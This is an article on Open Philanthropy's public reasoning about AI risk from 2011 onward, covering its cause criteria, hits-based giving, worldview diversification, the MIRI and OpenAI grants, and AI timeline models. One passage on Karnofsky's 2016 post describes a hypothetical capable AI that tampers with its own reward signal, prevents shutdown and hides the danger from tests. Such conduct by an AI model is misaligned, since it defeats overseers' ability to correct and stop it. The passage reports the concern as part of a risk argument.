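# Open Philanthropy's blog and its public reasoning on AI risk

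## How Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, 2011 to 2016

Open Philanthropy is an American grant-making organisation that tries to find the ways of giving that do the most good. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its staff have explained their reasoning in public since the beginning.

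Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) explained that GiveWell had limited its research by choosing its areas of focus in advance. GiveWell Labs would consider any giving opportunity in any sector. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on it, and donors committed at least $1 million at the outset. Good Ventures became a partner, and in August 2014 Karnofsky (2014) announced the project's new name in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. According to Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* (2014), the partners wanted a name that belonged to neither of them. At first it was only a brand, and staff still worked for one partner or the other. The project became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell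 (2017).

Karnofsky wrote most of the early essays, served as chief executive and left in April 2024. Coefficient Giving uses the blog to explain its philosophy of giving, review its progress and announce plans. Its website now hosts the old posts, dating back to 2011 and including those first published on GiveWell's blog, with editor's notes that some of the content may be out of date.

### Choosing causes

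Coefficient Giving holds that the choice of problem is arguably the most important decision a philanthropist makes. Most donors start from a cause they already care about, but Coefficient Giving's founders developed three criteria for choosing one: importance (how many people the problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others already spend on it), and tractability (how likely money is to bring progress).

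Neglectedness is the least obvious of these criteria. If a project plainly suits another funder, backing it either speeds it up a little or pays for something the other funder turned down for good reason. The criteria are aids to judgement, with no formula for combining them, and a cause can do very well on two and badly on the third. For years Karnofsky saw AI risk in roughly this way, as important and neglected but perhaps impossible to do anything about.

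### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Open Philanthropy published *Hits-Based Giving*, in which Karnofsky wrote that the organisation would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the good that each possible outcome would do, weighted by its probability. Karnofsky treated a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as no more or less promising than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

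Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Such examples may reflect survivorship bias, since failures tend to be forgotten. Karnofsky partly accepted this objection but replied that the donors he named would have appeared on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists even before their successes.

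A slightly larger example, with invented numbers, shows the policy's drawbacks. A funder has $20 million to give in grants of $1 million. Twenty safe grants prevent 500 deaths each, or 10,000 in all. Twenty long shots each have an independent 5% chance of preventing 20,000 deaths, so each prevents 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 in expectation, and together they prevent 20,000, twice as many as the safe grants. Yet the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. And if the true chance of success is 2%, each long shot prevents only 400 deaths in expectation, fewer than a safe grant. Twenty straight failures would not settle which figure was right, because they would have a 36% chance of occurring if the success rate were 5% and a 67% chance if it were 2%.

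This kind of giving conflicts with ordinary rules of caution, and Karnofsky listed the ones he would not follow. He would not require strong evidence, because producing it takes sustained funding, and ideas that already have strong evidence are seldom neglected. He would not defer to experts, though he would take it as a bad sign if none of them agreed. He also would not avoid controversy or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. To keep the public pages from distorting decisions, staff based their decisions on internal write-ups, which other staff later turned into public ones.

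The most contestable change was that Karnofsky stopped strictly avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual "bubbles". He shared a house with friends from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He wrote that if he had asked these friends to stand aside, he would have lost some of the advice he valued most. He kept weaker safeguards: staff would disclose their connections to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

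Staff still had to assess the three criteria, consider how much damage a misguided project could do, and know a field deeply or trust someone who did. Tuna and Karnofsky both had to approve every grant. Karnofsky wanted few people making decisions because he thought compromises among many people produce defensible grants but rarely extraordinary ones.

To outsiders, a funder that sets aside evidence and consensus looks just like an arrogant one. Karnofsky accepted that such a funder also risks actually being arrogant. He answered that the difference lies in conduct, and that a funder can state its doubts, work hard to be well informed, and refuse to deceive or coerce anyone for the sake of its ideas. This is a fair account of how to behave while making long bets, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether the bets are good. With success rates of a few percent, it may take decades for the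 results to show whether they are.

### Worldview diversification

Importance depends on values, which makes the criteria hard to apply. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016) compared malaria prevention with campaigns to get hens out of cages. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, $100 buys the equivalent of about 10,000 hen-years. Someone who values a hen-year as highly as a human year will find the campaigns 10,000 times as effective as malaria prevention. Someone who values it at a hundredth as much will still find them 100 times as effective, and someone who thinks hens do not suffer in any way that matters will find them worthless.

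Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs, moral and factual, that favours one kind of giving. A donor who maximises expected value can end up spending the whole budget on the causes that one worldview favours. For example, if the pro-hen view gives helping hens a 10,000-fold advantage over malaria nets, a 1% chance that the view is right still leaves a 100-fold advantage. An advocate for future generations can make the same argument for preventing human extinction.

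Part of Karnofsky's case for dividing the money rests on diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, once the best opportunities had funding, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He imagined ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the others. If one share of the budget does 1 unit of good under each of the nine and 5 under the best, an even split yields 9 + 5 = 14 units, while putting all ten shares into the best yields 2 × 5 = 10.

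By the same arithmetic, concentrating on the best worldview is the better choice once it is more than nine times as good as the others, and the hens were ahead by a factor of 10,000. Karnofsky conceded that the argument works only for worldviews of roughly similar expected value. He placed several worldviews "in the same ballpark" because he thought any of them might turn out to be the best guide if he reasoned better about the evidence he already had, though he admitted that he found this judgement hard to model formally.

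He also offered an argument that needs no common scale. If people with different values bargained before any of them knew who would be rich, they might well agree that whoever ended up with vastly more money would fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich party would give up perhaps half of what it could have achieved by its own standards, and the others would gain far more.

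Someone who believes the far future matters overwhelmingly will object that dividing money among worldviews is a deliberate waste. On that view, the stakes are so large that betting on the far future is right even if the case for it has a 99% chance of being mistaken. The current, rewritten version of the essay, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, responds by making moral disagreement its main argument. Worldviews may differ over what kind of thing matters, and then there is no neutral scale on which one could be a thousand times better than another. Coefficient Giving calls this position controversial and accepts that its giving will not maximise good by any single standard. This answer is better than an appeal to diminishing returns, though it leaves the size of each worldview's share to judgement. The practical effect on AI risk was large, because the cause could receive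 substantial funding without first being shown to do more good than malaria nets in a single calculation.

### From critic to advocate

Karnofsky had known the argument about AI since 2007, when he met supporters of the Singularity Institute, a small research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue whatever goals its makers gave it, and that almost any goals chosen without great care would be disastrous. The institute wanted to work out a theory of "Friendly" goals before anyone built such a machine.

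GiveWell's readers kept asking whether they should donate. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, told them not to, and gave three objections to the institute's case:

- Even if a hundred brilliant experts had checked the proof that a machine's goals were Friendly, he put the chance of catastrophe on switching it on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
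- The institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could run as a tool, much more safely.
- The feared scenario needed many specific things to come true together. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or close to meaningless above 90%.

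He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and few ways of testing itself, and in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, given the stakes. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", the name for arguments that an enormous payoff justifies acting on a negligible probability. He still called reducing extinction risks a promising cause and committed to looking into it.

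Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Yudkowsky responded to the second objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think.

Karnofsky later explained what changed his mind about AI risk, briefly on the blog and at length in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any really important topic has experts, and that if those experts ignored MIRI, they must have strong counterarguments. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular rebuttal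 in mind.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a case close to MIRI's. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem, and no critic in the field used the distinction between tools and agents, which Karnofsky had thought was a strong argument. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico, held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, persuaded him that there were no hidden counterarguments. The technology had also changed. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect.

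This change is creditable because it came from an expectation that failed. Some of the supporting reasoning was looser. GiveWell's preliminary review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), discussed an open letter on AI research priorities that many prominent scientists had signed after the conference. Staff saw a reason for concern if the signatories shared the worry about losing control of AI, and also if they had not thought about it, since that would mean the problem was neglected. Because staff would have drawn the same conclusion in either case, the letter was weak evidence for it.

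In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky described himself as a former sceptic who had become an advocate. He had concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks. He had also come to trust the effective altruism community more, and reading history had made him less insistent that doing good requires quick feedback. He was not certain that he had been right to change his mind, and he still sympathised with people who held his old views.

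### The two posts of May 2016

The case for acting on the new view came in a pair of posts. On 6 May Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" and defined it twice. In the rough definition, it is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed definition covers anything that meets one or more of these conditions:

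- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to drive such a transition itself.

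Neither definition strictly implies the other. Both are looser than the definition of "artificial general intelligence" as a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because a system could transform the world through one field of science while lacking most human abilities.

Karnofsky estimated the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at no less than 10% "with moderate robustness" and no less than 1% "with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident it would produce one of at least 1%.

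He found only weak support in surveys. In the 2014 survey he thought most useful, leading AI researchers gave a median year of 2024 and a mean of 2034 for a 10% chance of machines able to do most human jobs. He suspected that most had answered without much thought. He gave more weight to recent progress. The best error rate in a standard image-recognition contest had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%, and deep learning, a single general method, accounted for much of the improvement. He thought one to three more breakthroughs of similar breadth might be enough.

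Karnofsky gave most weight to a series of long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other researchers, they listed the core unsolved problems in AI. They found no problem that clearly required decades of trial and error, and their combined views implied a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three advisers were close friends, early in their careers and not a representative sample, and that the list was not public. He did not expect the post alone to convince outsiders of the estimate. He insisted that it differed from Pascal's Mugging, because a longer list of problems or advisers more pessimistic about progress would have lowered it. Readers had to take his word for that too, at least until Open Philanthropy published much fuller work on timelines in later years.

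Karnofsky made the argument for spending money in the second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but singled out misuse and accidents as two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. In the first, a government, terrorist group or other power-seeker uses a very powerful technology for its own ends. In the second, a capable system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. A program that learns to maximise its score in a video game is harmless, but a much more capable system acting in the real world might find that it can score highest by tampering with its own reward signal and preventing anyone from switching it off. Tests might miss the danger, since the behaviour could appear only once the system was capable and knowledgeable enough to carry it out. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident very likely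 overall. He gave less priority to job losses, which he expected to come gradually and to attract other funders.

On importance, he argued that even a 10% chance of such a change within 20 years outweighed anything the organisation had considered in American policy. On neglectedness, he pointed out that a few small groups worked on the risks, with little contact with mainstream researchers. The one other large private funder he knew of, Elon Musk, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit research company.

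Tractability remained the weak point. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and Karnofsky had long believed that technical work done so early would be obsolete by the time it arrived. He answered that this objection loses much of its force if AI comes within 20 years, the scenario that matters most to a funder acting now. He also pointed out that researchers had by then described concrete problems, such as how to build a learning system that does not tamper with its own rewards. Even if the first solutions proved useless, people trained with the money could work on later ones.

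Staff also sought feedback on the plan from AI researchers they did not know well, and deliberately approached sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with established academics or senior industry researchers. Most of those researchers had spent little time on the subject and seemed broadly supportive. But a few prominent people whom staff suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so the 25 conversations were probably not representative of the 35 requested. Karnofsky's claim that the conversations increased confidence only slightly seems about right.

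He worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber" that reinforced his sense of the cause's importance. The 25 conversations were a partial check on this, but he still listed it among his reservations. He also worried that grants in this area could do harm. Publicity about AI risk had already produced exaggerated news stories, and he thought government regulation of AI as it existed in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or harmful, because it could slow useful work or drive research underground or abroad. A grantee paid to study misuse would have reason to seek attention, which might make such regulation more likely. He proposed funding careful public analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts advised against it for the foreseeable future.

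He announced that the organisation would commit mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and would formally review the commitment after about a year. He saw few grants that were ready to make, and warned that it could be a long time before the organisation recommended large sums.

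## Grants explained in public, 2015 to 2020

In 2015, Open Philanthropy made its first grant on AI risk, giving $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, which had invited researchers to propose projects on making AI safe and beneficial. Elon Musk was already funding about $6 million of these projects, and Open Philanthropy contributed after concluding that there were more good proposals than his money could cover.

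Open Philanthropy explained the grant on a public page, as it did with every grant at the time. Foundations commonly ask applicants to write proposals. Helen Toner, who managed the process, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy instead decided mainly from conversations and short documents, then published its own account of why it liked the grant and what might go wrong. She thought this saved applicants from tailoring documents to each funder. The fuller pages also covered plans for follow-up and any personal ties. Grantees usually read the page before publication, which could have softened the criticism, but MIRI's page still contained plenty.

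### The MIRI grants

In 2012 Karnofsky had told donors not to support the group that became MIRI. Four years later Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000. By then MIRI had turned to a theoretical programme called Agent Foundations, on how a highly reliable AI system ought to reason. Much of it concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), gave the example of the digits of π. After seeing enough of them, a reasoner should think a far-off digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3, even without a proof. Soares thought any advanced AI system would have to reason about claims it had no time to check, though he did not expect real systems to run on formal logic. He doubted that people could make an advanced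 system safe without understanding in principle how it did this kind of reasoning.

Few people outside MIRI could judge this work, so Open Philanthropy set up a special review. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to show what another recruit might contribute. Four technical advisers took part: Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked with MIRI. Two of them read each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI presented the fifth result, "logical induction", in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

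The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario Open Philanthropy cared about most. Reviewers found the progress in the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a paper on getting theorem-proving software to reason about itself, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Overall, the output looked like one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor.

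Open Philanthropy therefore rejected a larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for paying $500,000 anyway:

- Its assessment might be wrong. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers, and other funders were unlikely to support such unusual work.
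- MIRI brought researchers into a tiny field, generally without drawing them away from the top AI laboratories, and its pessimism about standard methods added variety.
- MIRI had started a second programme, closer to machine learning, that might turn out better.
- MIRI had written in depth about how to give machines the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. Advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support.
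- Its senior staff had put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more.

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would best signal its attitude. It also wrote that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk.

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable on the whole, but objected that two papers the reviewers had thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction. Soares conceded that neither paper was compelling alone. One gave a method for keeping probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1, and the other gave a method for learning from observed patterns. The simplest ways to achieve these two aims had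 seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine them produced logical induction, a stronger result.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had asked Soares to predict the reviews. Soares gave each of the four papers between an 8% and a 25% chance of a "good" rating from an outside reviewer. He gave the theorem-proving paper, the one that impressed its reviewer, only 10%. MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the bad reviews were weak evidence against the research. But outside reviewers would then have trouble telling good work from bad, and a funder would have to decide on other grounds, as Open Philanthropy largely did.

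In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support earlier than planned, with $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to the figure it had rejected in 2016. A machine learning researcher who was interested in safety, and whom others in the field regarded as outstanding, had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic. It was still sceptical of the research on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but it now had stronger reason to think that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

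Open Philanthropy also said that it would not have offered this much to any laboratory based on one review. By then it had made several other AI grants, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. The decision makes sense under hits-based giving, because one excellent judge's enthusiasm can indicate a higher chance of great success even if the average opinion stays low. The risk is that a funder who keeps asking reviewers will eventually find an enthusiastic one.

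### OpenAI and the board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, sixty times the first MIRI grant. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money itself to do some good, but justified the grant mainly by the influence it would gain through the partnership.

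Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it was fairly likely that OpenAI would have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on risk. It also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so it preferred being in a position to respond to events over funding any particular line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week to encourage analysis of future policy problems and work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Open Philanthropy hoped that safety research at a leading laboratory would give the subject legitimacy and offer its researchers careers.

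When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might increase the danger if safety came to depend on keeping some breakthroughs secure. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI but expected that some might arise.

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two organizations agreed about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. These are sensible questions, but Open Philanthropy set no measurable standard for answering them, and Karnofsky, who was best placed to answer, would be judging his own influence.

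Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising it, and that they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, best fitted its aims. Staff also consulted other laboratories and safety groups, but Open Philanthropy did not describe any panel of outside reviewers like the one it had recruited for MIRI.

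Some observers thought the seat was cheap, because $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI eventually expected to have. The blogger Ben Hoffman drew the opposite conclusion in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that donors would later see Open Philanthropy funding both OpenAI and safety-focused groups, hear none of them criticize OpenAI, and assume that they all approved of it.

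Commenters on the post suggested other explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat only to make it easier to refuse other organisations. Donors had pledged a billion dollars but not necessarily paid it, so $30 million could matter a lot. One commenter doubted that OpenAI needed the endorsement, since it already had money, famous founders and the recruits it wanted. Hoffman replied that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that he thought made AI more dangerous. Neither side could settle whether influence over OpenAI would be worth the grant, because that depended on what Karnofsky did with the seat.

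The argument revived after OpenAI released ChatGPT and began to compete with the largest technology companies. Critics said the grant had helped OpenAI look committed to safety, encouraged people worried about AI risk to take jobs there, and perhaps sped up AI development. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have existed anyway and, with less money, would probably have turned to investors sooner. They also argued that even a modest shift of OpenAI's attention towards safety would outweigh a tiny acceleration. Some believed the board seat had brought improvements that confidentiality agreements kept secret. Outsiders cannot weigh any such improvements against the possible harm.

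Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment to the board that September. According to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, Toner succeeded Karnofsky, her former manager at Open Philanthropy. John Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, inferred that Karnofsky had picked her, though he found no press release about Karnofsky's departure.

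Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. Altman soon returned, and by May 2024 Toner was no longer a director (Fortune, 2024). Critics took the failed dismissal as a sign that the grant had bought little control. Defenders pointed out that Altman might well not have returned, and that the same critics would then have judged the grant's influence very differently.

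A copy of the OpenAI grant page from April 2024 contains none of the planned reviews. Open Philanthropy had changed its general policy by then. In *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, Morgan Davis (2018) explained that staff had once expected to publish an in-depth review of every grant. They now thought this taught them little, because a long shot can easily fail even when the reasoning behind it is sound. Instead, they would talk informally with grantees about every six months and prioritize publishing unusually informative results.

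This is a good reason not to review every small bet, but a weaker one for not reviewing a $30 million grant with its own stated tests. Open Philanthropy had also already shown that it could review a grant candidly. After a year and a half, it reported that about eight of the 37 projects in the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals would probably not have been funded without its money. Six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, thought it was worth the money but was less sure it was worth his time.

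### The AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students in machine learning through its AI Fellowship. In 2018 it chose the first class of seven from more than 180 applicants, at an estimated cost of $1,245,000 over five years. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of research. Fellows could decide for themselves which research would help most. Open Philanthropy also wanted to build a community among the fellows, so it planned for them to meet once or twice a year.

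Competition for the Open Phil AI Fellowship grew between 2020, when Open Philanthropy selected 10 fellows from more than 380 applicants, and 2021, when it selected four from 397. It had selected eight fellows in 2019, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, and it added 11 in 2022. The five classes totaled 40 people and about $8.7 million. Asya Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) offered up to five years of support, with tuition, fees and a stipend of $40,000 a year.

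Open Philanthropy's announcements of the classes describe what the fellows had already done, so they are little help in judging the fellowship's results. Noam Brown, for example, had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker, before he joined the 2018 class. Students this strong would probably have done well without the fellowship. A fair test would compare the share of fellows who went on to work on AI risk with the share among applicants who narrowly missed out.

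### Shorter write-ups

In September 2016, the month MIRI announced its grant, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy had stopped explaining every grant in detail. His two posts on AI risk that May had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. The reasoning increasingly rested on long conversations with specialists, so general readers could not see the whole case and offered few helpful criticisms. Publicity could also help opponents anticipate a grantee's plans, and publicity about work on AI risk could make Open Philanthropy look alarmist to some people and obsessed with technology to others. Decisions now rested on internal write-ups, so every public page was extra work. Karnofsky preferred the word "openness" because "transparency" suggested that the organisation would disclose nearly everything.

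The drawbacks were real, but Karnofsky may have underrated what outsiders could contribute. Hoffman's objection seven months later relied on the reasons Open Philanthropy had given in public. He could reject several more charitable explanations because they contradicted the write-up.

In a March 2017 update to her post, Toner wrote that almost every grant would still get a database entry with basic information. Staff were more likely to write at length about large, controversial or especially interesting grants. The update also set out a "50/40/10 rule" for trusting programme officers. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% could go ahead without either condition, after basic checks and a much shorter approval process.

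Open Philanthropy called grants of this last kind "discretionary". One was a grant of $100,000 over two years to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy explained it in a few sentences. It stated the amount and purpose, said that the grant renewed an earlier one, and expressed no reservations.

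## Research reports and policy posts, 2016 to 2023

As Open Philanthropy wrote less about individual grants, its staff wrote far more about the questions behind them, work they called "worldview investigations". The priority given to AI risk depended on how soon transformative AI might come. In 2016 Karnofsky had estimated a chance of at least 10% within 20 years, relying mostly on private discussions, and he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. Luke Muehlhauser, a staff researcher and former executive director of MIRI, listed open problems whose answers might change the organisation's strategy in *Technical and philosophical questions that might affect our grantmaking* (2017).

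In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Muehlhauser advised authors on how to make long reports on speculative questions easier for outsiders to judge. They should open with a summary that links to the fuller arguments, and mark the considerations that matter most. For each major claim, they should state how confident they are and whether their support comes from, for example, a careful study of the papers, a quick skim or a vague impression. In a report on insomnia treatments, Muehlhauser said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five systematic reviews of a certain kind, and that his cost estimates came from "vague memories" of conversations. He thought GiveWell's charity reviews, one of which had 125 endnotes, went further than was practical for most analysts.

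Muehlhauser applied these rules in his 2017 report on consciousness and moral patienthood, that is, on which beings matter morally for their own sake. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on farm animals, so his conclusions affected its budget. He surveyed many kinds of evidence and stated his four starting assumptions: consciousness is physical, depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, has some apparent features that are illusions, and has no sharp boundary. He found no clear line between conscious and unconscious species, so he gave probabilities of consciousness, about 80% for chickens and 10% for fruit flies. He warned that he had little reason to think these judgements were well calibrated.

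### Biological anchors

An early Muehlhauser report on AI timelines ended with a 70% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 120 years, too wide to guide a funder. Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, tried to improve on this with a quantitative model. When she posted it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to share it widely, because the numbers were still changing and did not represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster.

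Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. Nobody knew the answer, so she took guesses from biology, her "anchors", and gave each a weight:

- **A human lifetime (5%).** If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had already taken nearly a third of that to train and was plainly not transformative. Cotra scaled the figure up and still gave it little weight.
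- **A neural network about as powerful as a brain (65%).** Here she estimated the cost of training such a network from the way costs had grown for smaller ones.
- **The genome (10%).** This anchor uses a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- **Evolution (10%).** This is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since they first evolved.

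She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low, according to a summary of the model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends.

For the neural network anchor, the computation needed for training is F × H × D. F is the computation the network uses per second of its experience, D is the number of training examples, and H is the "horizon", the number of seconds the network must act before its performance can be measured. With figures close to Cotra's, 10^16 for F and 22 trillion for D, a one-second horizon gives about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. A one-hour horizon multiplies that by 3,600. Cotra did not know which horizon would be needed, so she split the 65% probability she gave this anchor among short, medium and long horizons.

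She then estimated how quickly developers could reach these totals:

1. **Better algorithms** reduce the computation needed for a given result. One study of image recognition had found that the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed about 30 months, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI.
2. **Cheaper hardware** buys more computation per dollar. She assumed that the price would halve about every two and a half years.
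3. **Bigger budgets** would take the most expensive training run to about $1 billion by 2025. After that she had spending double every two years until it reached about 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

For each future year, the model gives the probability that the largest affordable training run meets the requirement. The Astral Codex Ten blog reported the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

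In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. Her main reason was that she had previously pictured AI that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, including scientists, but now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough. If such AI made progress ten times faster, ten more years of work on an AI scientist would take one. She also thought short-horizon training might be enough for such systems, and AI had improved faster than she expected.

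Readers of the *Two-year update* noticed that Cotra's estimated chance of transformative AI fell from 3.75% a year in the late 2030s to 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on AI could not keep rising so quickly forever, so if the boom did not produce transformative AI, the yearly chance would fall. One reader answered that accounting for uncertainty about when spending would slow would make the drop gentler.

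Her colleagues approached the question from other directions:

- Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on brain computation concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain.
- David Roodman (2020) fitted a curve to 12,000 years of world economic output. Growth has sped up so much over that time that the curve's median path reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign of instability and did not expect it to happen literally.
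- Tom Davidson's first 2021 report, on "semi-informative priors", ignored how AI works and asked how often ambitious research goals succeed after a given number of years of trying. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 8%.
- Davidson's second 2021 report gave at least a 10% chance that AI would drive the world economy to grow by 30% a year this century.
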